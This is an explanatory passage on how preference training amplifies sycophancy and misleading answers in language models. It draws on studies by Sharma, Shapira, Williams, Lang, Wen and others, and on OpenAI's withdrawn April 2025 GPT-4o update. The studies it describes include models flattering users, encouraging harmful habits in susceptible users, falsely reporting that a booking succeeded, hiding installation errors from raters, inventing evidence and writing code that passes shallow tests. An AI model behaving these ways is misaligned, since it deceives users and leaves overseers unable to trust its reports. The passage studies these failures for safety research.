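In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five now-obsolete assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

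To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced for its early assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The team then fitted a relative of the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

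Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they have the same amount, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's influence on the choice. The formula correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

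No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50 to 56 per cent corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.24, slightly more than the one assumed for rhymed poems. Amplification could therefore turn this advantage into a large change in the policy. The estimate depends on GPT-4's judgement of which answer was closer to the user's views.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed each misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model for Claude 2 gave the sycophantic answer a higher score than a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

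The 95 per cent figure overstates how strongly the reward model favours agreement. A person wrote the bare corrections, while the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another Anthropic reward model, so much of the difference could come from detail and polish. The 45 per cent figure is fairer because both answers gave reasons, but it still compares an unusually persuasive falsehood with an ordinary explanation.

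Crowdworkers compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, without internet access. They tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Flattery had little influence on them because they were judging someone else's mistaken belief, and at the harder levels they may not have known which answer was true.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model made some kinds of sycophancy worse, but not all. When the reward model picked the best of 32 answers, the policy adopted users' wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the policy repeated more of users' mistakes, and its feedback on their writing depended more on whether users said they liked the text. The policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had also contributed.

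Claude 2's reward model often picked a sycophantic answer when a better one was available. Researchers told a policy to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers to each of the hardest prompts. The reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75 per cent of these prompts, whereas a perfect judge of truth would have done so for about 25 per cent.

### When optimisation raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases agreement and when it reduces it. They apply the covariance result derived earlier to prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree with the user. In the notation used so far, with $\beta$ as the penalty weight, optimisation changes that share by

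$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}, \qquad m_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big], \quad m_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If the penalty is strong, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average score. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap. With a weaker penalty, the exponential gives the highest scores far more weight, so a few answers with exceptionally high scores can determine whether agreement rises.

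Take a prompt to which half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user's mistake. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99 per cent score 0.9, but one in a hundred is so charming that it scores 1.5. The agreeing answers average 0.906, so the mean reward gap favours correction. The exact solution nevertheless gives these results:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Answers that agree after optimisation |
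|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% |

With the same reward model, this policy becomes more honest under light optimisation but agrees with the user almost every time under heavy optimisation. A developer who tested only the first two settings would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues trace the mean reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ can show which kind raters favour, so the team defines rater bias as the average log-odds over such pairs:

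$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores. If the reward model fits the raters exactly, $B$ therefore equals the mean reward gap, and a positive $B$ means that weak optimisation increases agreement.

$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, raters might choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where that answer is terrible. They would then prefer agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons, yet $B$ would be about −0.1. A negative $B$ offers little protection in practice, because stronger optimisation would eliminate the terrible answers and keep the agreeable ones that raters like.

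Real reward models don't fit raters exactly. The team proves that the mean reward gap is still at least $B$ minus an allowance for the reward model's error. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the average error is 2 percentage points, the allowance is 0.22, slightly more than a 55-to-45 bias. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a bias of that size produces a gap, though it may well do so.

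### A penalty for agreeing with falsehoods

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. On prompts with a false claim, it subtracts

$$\max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

from the score of every agreeing answer. Of all the policies that agree with the user no more often than the reference policy, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in KL divergence. In the example above, with $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.27 points and returns the agreement rate to 50 per cent.

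The agreeing answers can still change when their overall rate is held constant. The penalty is the same for all of them, so it leaves their relative probabilities as optimisation set them. In the example, charming answers would rise from 1 per cent of the agreeing answers to 99.9 per cent, so the user would receive bad agreement as often as before, but it would be much more appealing.

The correction also needs a detector of agreement and a way to tell that the user's claim is false. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit a faulty detector just as it exploits a faulty reward model. They did not test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

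One set of experiments measured how often public reward models favour agreement. Each prompt contained a planted user mistake, and a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested a wrong one.

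The team then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. Under best-of-n selection, sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. They had measured the gap on answers from a different model, so the prediction carried over from one policy to another. But they used the same reward models to measure the gap and to select the answers, and no human raters took part. The experiments therefore support the link from reward to policy, while the link from raters to reward rests on the mathematics and on earlier evidence such as Sharma and colleagues' comparisons.

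### When the user is the rater

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an answer that supports a user's mistake out of politeness, or because they share the mistaken belief. They conjecture that if shared beliefs matter, training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's helpfulness data wrote the prompts and judged the answers, while those who judged the 266 misconceptions had not written the prompts.

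People do seem to like agreement in their own conversations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes one study with hypothetical situations and another in which participants talked to a model live. It reports that participants in both studies rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than other answers. This fits the conjecture, but a direct test would compare users' ratings with outsiders' ratings of the same answers.

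Users are always the raters when a chat product collects feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Unlike raters in a preference comparison, they see only one answer, so a person who enjoys being agreed with never sees the correction that might have served them better. They also rate the answer immediately, before acting on its advice. Developers like these data because they are free and arrive continuously from real conversations.

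### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

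OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

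Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.10 points lower than corrections, while user feedback scores them 0.30 points higher. With the primary signal alone and a penalty weight of 0.05, training divides the odds of agreement by about 7.4. If user feedback receives 30 per cent of the weight, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.02 points and training multiplies the odds by about 1.5. This moderate change in the weights reverses the direction of training, even though neither group of raters has changed its tastes.

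Before launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally and was researching related problems, but its launch tests did not measure sycophancy. It chose the favourable results over the testers' unease and launched the update.

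The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI says such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well on those ratings whether or not its answers have improved. The testers applied OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, so their impressions were more independent evidence.

Outsiders can confirm that users complained and that OpenAI withdrew the update, but not the cause, because OpenAI has not published the reward signals, their weights or the results of training the same model without the user-feedback signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

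Press accounts add little independent evidence about the cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, repeats OpenAI's explanation. It also says testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI says only that some testers were more concerned about changes in them.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the update was a case of amplification, because OpenAI changed the signal by adding a new group of raters who favoured agreement more strongly. Neither statement contains evidence that users had begun to judge answers differently. Retraining the reward signal on more thumbs-up data would have made the problem worse. OpenAI instead promised to test for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

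### Policies that singled out susceptible users

Several months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied repeated training on this kind of feedback, using language models in place of users. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model talked to the simulated users, who rated its answers. Especially good and bad conversations then became training examples for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

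The team designed four situations in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

| Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
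| A user asks a politically loaded question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The Llama model had already received safety training and started out behaving well in nearly all of these conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

For the conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users sensible. Only 2 per cent gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, and the background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained policy encouraged harmful behaviour in this group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on the exact wording of the descriptions, and it held even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

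The exact solution of the RLHF objective sets the best answers separately for each prompt, which helps explain why so small a group was enough. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, the best policy for susceptible users is the same whether they make up 2 per cent of the population or all of it. A smaller group supplies fewer examples, so training takes longer to find the behaviour.

Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find. If a policy misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users, the overall rate of bad conversations rises by at most 2 percentage points, which is easy to miss in an average. Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests often showed no change even in policies trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference from the original model.

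The two obvious remedies were unreliable. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, which improved the policy's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the policy switched from making false claims about the booking to discouraging the user from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

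These experiments show what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do, because the team instructed the simulated users to give such ratings. The team also concedes that its simulation of people trying something harmful was unrealistic, but argues that a few such users would be enough. That argument is reasonable for the targeting result, although real conversations may contain fainter clues about who is susceptible than the descriptions in the experiment.

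### Where sycophancy enters training

Later models still agree with users too readily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families.

High scores in finished models don't show that preference training caused the behaviour. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure. Another measured how often it agreed with the user's stated opinion, where 50 per cent would be neutral. A third measured social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings and avoiding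 direct advice. Each table cell gives three scores, taken after fine-tuning on example answers, after preference training and in the released model.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6% | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9% | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7% | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5% | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5% |
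| Social sycophancy | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5% | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8% | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent for OLMo 3, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly arises before preference training.

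However, percentage points understate changes near the top of the scale. When Tülu 3's opinion score rose from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent, the odds of agreement doubled. The mixed results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts that sycophancy increases only where the reward favours agreement, but they count against the broader claim that preference training usually makes models more sycophantic.

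Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for both shifting towards an answer the user suggests and giving up an answer when the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Base models already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. But the three base models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the model it came from.

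Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model's lead is the log-probability of its original answer minus that of the answer the user suggests. The model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts this difference by more than the lead. If a claim shifts it by 2 points in two models, a model with a lead of 1 changes its answer and a model with a lead of 3 does not, although the claim affected both equally. Later training multiplied the leads by about 2 to 20. A released model can therefore look more independent than its predecessor just because it is more certain of its answers, including the wrong ones.

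In conversation, preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give up a correct answer but made OLMo 2 more likely to do so. Yang and colleagues found the same difference between Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports that sycophancy emerged in OLMo 3 during preference training. Training the same model with six other methods that contrast good and bad answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so the effect was not specific to DPO.

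Yang and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data as well. In each model's internal representations, they found a direction they could adjust to make answers more or less sycophantic, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But in all three models' preference data, the chosen answers activated it more strongly on average than the rejected ones, so the comparisons also leaned towards sycophancy.

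Even the fine-tuning data may reflect human preferences. Stronger models that had gone through preference training wrote much of it, so a preference for agreement could pass from their raters to a new model, as ChatGPT's goblins passed from one generation to the next. Yang and colleagues could not trace this route because the developers of the stronger models have not published their training data.

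## Wrong answers that convince raters

In Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions, crowdworkers chose the truth less reliably as the questions got harder, even though the answers didn't flatter them. A rater who can't check an answer has to go by how convincing it looks, and training on such choices may teach a policy to be convincing instead of right. Both sides in the main dispute on this subject accept that this incentive exists, but they disagree about whether a well-known 2024 experiment shows it affecting ordinary RLHF or only a faulty version.

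### How a policy can gain by hiding an error

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a policy has done. In its main example, an assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs those drivers. The rater sees only the log. The assistant can attempt the CUDA installation normally, so that the log records success or failure, or it can suppress error messages. If it suppresses them and the installation fails, the log ends after the drivers, just as it would if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA.

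Suppose the installation works half the time and a hidden failure is one point worse than a visible one. A rater who sees the short log thinks the assistant is as likely to have stopped early as to have hidden a failure.

| What happens after the drivers are in place | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
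| CUDA fails and the log hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stops | 1 | −2 |

The rater values the short log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. The rater therefore prefers it to an honest error message and, by the Bradley-Terry formula, picks it 88 per cent of the time. Averaged over successes and failures, honest logging is worth 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth only 3.0, but the rater values it at 4.5, so a policy trained on this rater's choices learns to hide them, even though the rater is neither lazy nor gullible. With these values, the rater stops favouring hidden errors only when more than 83 per cent sure that a short log conceals a failure.

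In general, the reward model learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

where $s$ is what happened, $O(s)$ is the part the rater sees, $B$ is the rater's belief about what could have produced it, and $G$ is true value. Training then favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. If that policy is not truly the best one, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, Lang and colleagues prove that the trained policy must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy scores better than the truly best policy while the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the policy gives up true value while reducing how much the rater underestimates it.

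The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the trained policy must be overestimated more or underestimated less than the best policy.

Overjustification can happen when a rater is too suspicious. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a short log hides a failure. The best policy stops after installing the drivers. Its true value is 1, but the rater estimates it at −4.4. The trained policy instead attempts the installation with full logging because the rater can then see what happened, even though this is worth −2.5 on average.

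Developers who knew exactly what raters believed could build that into the formula that fits the reward model. This correction led to the best policy in three of four small simulations, but failed in the one that used the numbers in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from comparisons how the rater values each kind of success separately.

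In this theory the rater's beliefs never change, so training amplifies a constant weakness. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would give accurate feedback even without seeing everything. The theory identifies what training rewards, but it cannot measure how much real raters miss.

### Three minutes for a 5,000-token passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea with human raters on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a collection with about 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

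None of the rewards used in the main training runs measured correctness directly. For question answering, the team tried two reward models. One was trained specifically for the task, to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study with no time limit. The other was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so it wrote a rule to imitate raters. In a pilot, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The team therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest APPS tests, which were the ones the untrained model's programs passed most often. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63).

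Once the model had been trained, 35 freelancers judged the arguments and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The freelancers saw the question, the full passage, both options and the model's argument. They had three minutes, though reading an average passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

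Raters approved more answers after RLHF, but the models had hardly become more accurate. The team also measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct. To keep the comparison fair, they included only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
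|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first and last rows give the study's headline figures, rises of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Each is based on roughly 100 questions, enough that a chance selection of questions is unlikely to explain the rise. For programming, the number of raters is a bigger limitation. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after RLHF, but the test comparing each student's error rates before and after is only just significant (p = 0.049).

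Lower effort doesn't explain the mistakes. The freelancers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

### What the raters missed

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and in some arguments the model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One rater accepted a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals because of its made-up economic statistics.

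Programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters had to rely more on their own tests. In one published example, the untrained model's program passed 58.1 per cent of the APPS tests, and its clear structure let a rater see that it missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6 per cent, but it passed all three tests the rater wrote, so the rater approved it.

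The model need not have learned anything about people to produce this result. Training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and raters also used simple tests. Both therefore missed errors that such tests don't catch, and more optimisation produced more programs with those errors. The researchers call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because they used what they considered a standard RLHF pipeline and did not set out to produce misleading answers.

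"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" contrasts a model that learned to mislead raters through RLHF with models that researchers deliberately build to deceive. A published detection method that reads a model's internal activations almost perfectly identified the faulty programs that one deliberately deceptive model was built to write. On the RLHF-trained model, the method did little better than chance, possibly because a model that has simply made a mistake need not have any internal record that its answer is wrong.

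### Bugs in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the pipeline was standard. While trying to extend the experiment, they reproduced its simulated result for question answering with the general reward model, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. Even the original team's published starting model chose B for 88.5 per cent of questions.

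They traced this to two faults in the code for question answering:

- The reward models never saw the passage. They scored an argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but had no way to check it against the story.
- The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

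A policy in this position can do little better than guess and then make the guess sound good. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. In the setting that the critics reproduced, random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and the original model was right about 52 per cent of the time before RLHF and about 50 per cent afterwards.

The programming task had a milder version of the second fault. The code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which shortened about a third of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that is harder to read, one of the traits that had misled raters.

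### The corrected run

The critics then repeated one of the three settings, question answering with a general reward model, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also made the policy give its reasoning before its answer. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and reward rose with it.

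The run shows that a policy can earn reward by being right when both it and the reward model have the story. It doesn't isolate the effect of the two bugs, because other things changed as well. The new reward model is also told that a checker marks which quotations match the story word for word, and that it should distrust the rest. Invented quotations had been one of the main ways of misleading raters, and with this check they earn much less reward.

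Another run kept the new model and the other changes but restored the two bugs. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the missing text mattered. But reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define here as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the two bugs account for all of the reward hacking in the simulation, because restoring the bugs should then have brought it back.

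By the critics' account, reward rose during training in every condition, including this one. Under their definition, a policy that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance is not hacking the reward, but it is still learning to win its judge's approval without becoming more accurate, which was the original worry.

The critics did not rerun the other two settings, question answering with the task-specific reward model (24.1 points) and programming (18.3 points). They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong. They cite limited computing resources and time as reasons for leaving out further tests, as each run took about three days on eight high-end chips.

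### What remains in dispute

The original researchers replied that both features of their setup were realistic. Popular training software often truncates long texts, they say, and many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long source. They stand by the description "unintended", but accept that where to draw the line is debatable.

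The reply is reasonable about raters' limits but only partly answers the criticism. A reward model without the passage is like a rater who has never seen it, but the raters in the study had the passage and three minutes to search it. Truncating the policy's own input has nothing to do with raters' limits. Real companies may make the same mistake, but a developer who noticed it would fix it, because a model can't answer questions about text it hasn't received.

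One control in the original study supports its case. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and raters' false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. If this control used the same shortened passages, models could still learn some correct answers from them. The result suggests that the reward was the main problem, which fits both the general theory and the first of the two bugs.

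Both sides agree that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. They also don't challenge the human measurements, which show that people in a hurry accepted more wrong answers from these particular models after RLHF. The two sides disagree about how much of that increase would remain if the policy and the reward model received the information they need.

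The original question-answering figures are poor evidence about such a pipeline. The two faults kept the policy from finding the right answer and the reward model from recognising it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness. Lang and colleagues' theory would predict both results, since the reward model without the story is an extreme case of a judge who sees only part of the relevant information.

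The programming result is more reliable. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect there. Its weakness is that the researchers used a rule they had written in place of human feedback. The result shows what happens when training rewards a check as shallow as the raters' own, but a reward model fitted to many raters' verdicts might have caught some errors that two easy tests miss.

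*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a test with a marketplace setting, including unverified claims and "paltering", the use of true statements to give a false impression. Higher ratings thus came with less trustworthy wording, but counting such phrases doesn't show how many false answers the evaluators accepted.

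*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting another party's belief, not for accuracy. When that party was stubborn, the models went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Ordinary RLHF rewards both persuasion and whatever raters manage to check, so this result is a poor guide to how quickly fabrication would increase there.

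How much raters can check depends partly on how long they have, which Wen and colleagues did not vary. The people who established QuALITY's correct answers had no time limit, so careful readers can answer the questions. A more decisive experiment would train a policy with the full passages, then give some raters three minutes and others as long as they liked. If RLHF raised the false positive rate only among the hurried raters, developers could reduce the problem by paying raters to spend more time. If the rate rose in both groups, developers would need better ways of checking answers, such as verified quotations or stronger tests.

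## Do the raters themselves change?

A constant weakness in the raters is enough to explain nearly every case so far. Training could exploit the hurried freelancers in the study by Wen and colleagues, for example, without changing how they judged answers. The policy changes a rater only if its answers cause that person to judge the same pair of answers differently than before. Direct evidence of this is scarce, so most of the evidence below comes from people doing related work, such as developers grading a model's output or participants in online surveys.

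### Criteria that form during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic tests for a language model's output. The developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that agree best with those marks. Nine people who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in one sentence.

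The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, at first failed any output in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items were proper nouns. Another participant became unsure whether a rule against hashtags also ruled out "Nike" when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

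A new criterion can reverse a rater's preference between two answers if they differ on it. Relaxing a rule affects comparisons less, because a rater who lowers the pass mark for both answers may still prefer the same one. But an answer with one improper item may now tie with a flawless one.

Consistent grades don't prove that a rater's standards haven't changed. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier marks.

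Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they were grading. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover their students' common mistakes. If they are right, each new policy could lead raters to new criteria. The study can't establish that, because no participant graded a second model's outputs for comparison or regraded the same outputs a week later. The participants were also developers deciding what they wanted from a product, while paid raters usually follow someone else's guidelines.

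### How instructions and questions change choices

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests how far guidance can change people's choices when their underlying aims stay the same. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game on a grid, then compared pairs of short paths. In one version, the vehicle loses one point for every move and gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal.

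Training a system on these choices requires an assumption about what people are comparing. They might compare partial return, the points collected along the path, or regret, the amount by which the path falls short of the best possible driving. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. One path goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin, scoring −2 points. The other goes three moves towards the goal, scoring −3. If people compare partial returns, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they will choose the first path 73 per cent of the time. But the first path wastes five points (six extra moves, less the coin) and the second wastes none, so if people compare regret, the formula predicts that they will choose the second path 99 per cent of the time.

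The researchers tried to push people towards one measure or the other:

| Change | People per group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's score on the measure | 39 to 43 | Significant shift towards either measure |
| Teaching people to calculate the measure | 10 | Significant shift towards either measure |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Significant shift towards partial return, none towards regret |
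| Changing only the question | 9 | Small but significant shift towards partial return, no significant shift towards regret |

In the last row, the question "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Except in the first experiment, every group judged the same pairs, so the choice of pairs can't explain the differences. The participants also knew the true scoring rules throughout. So people with the same aims can express different preferences depending on what an interface shows them or how a question is worded.

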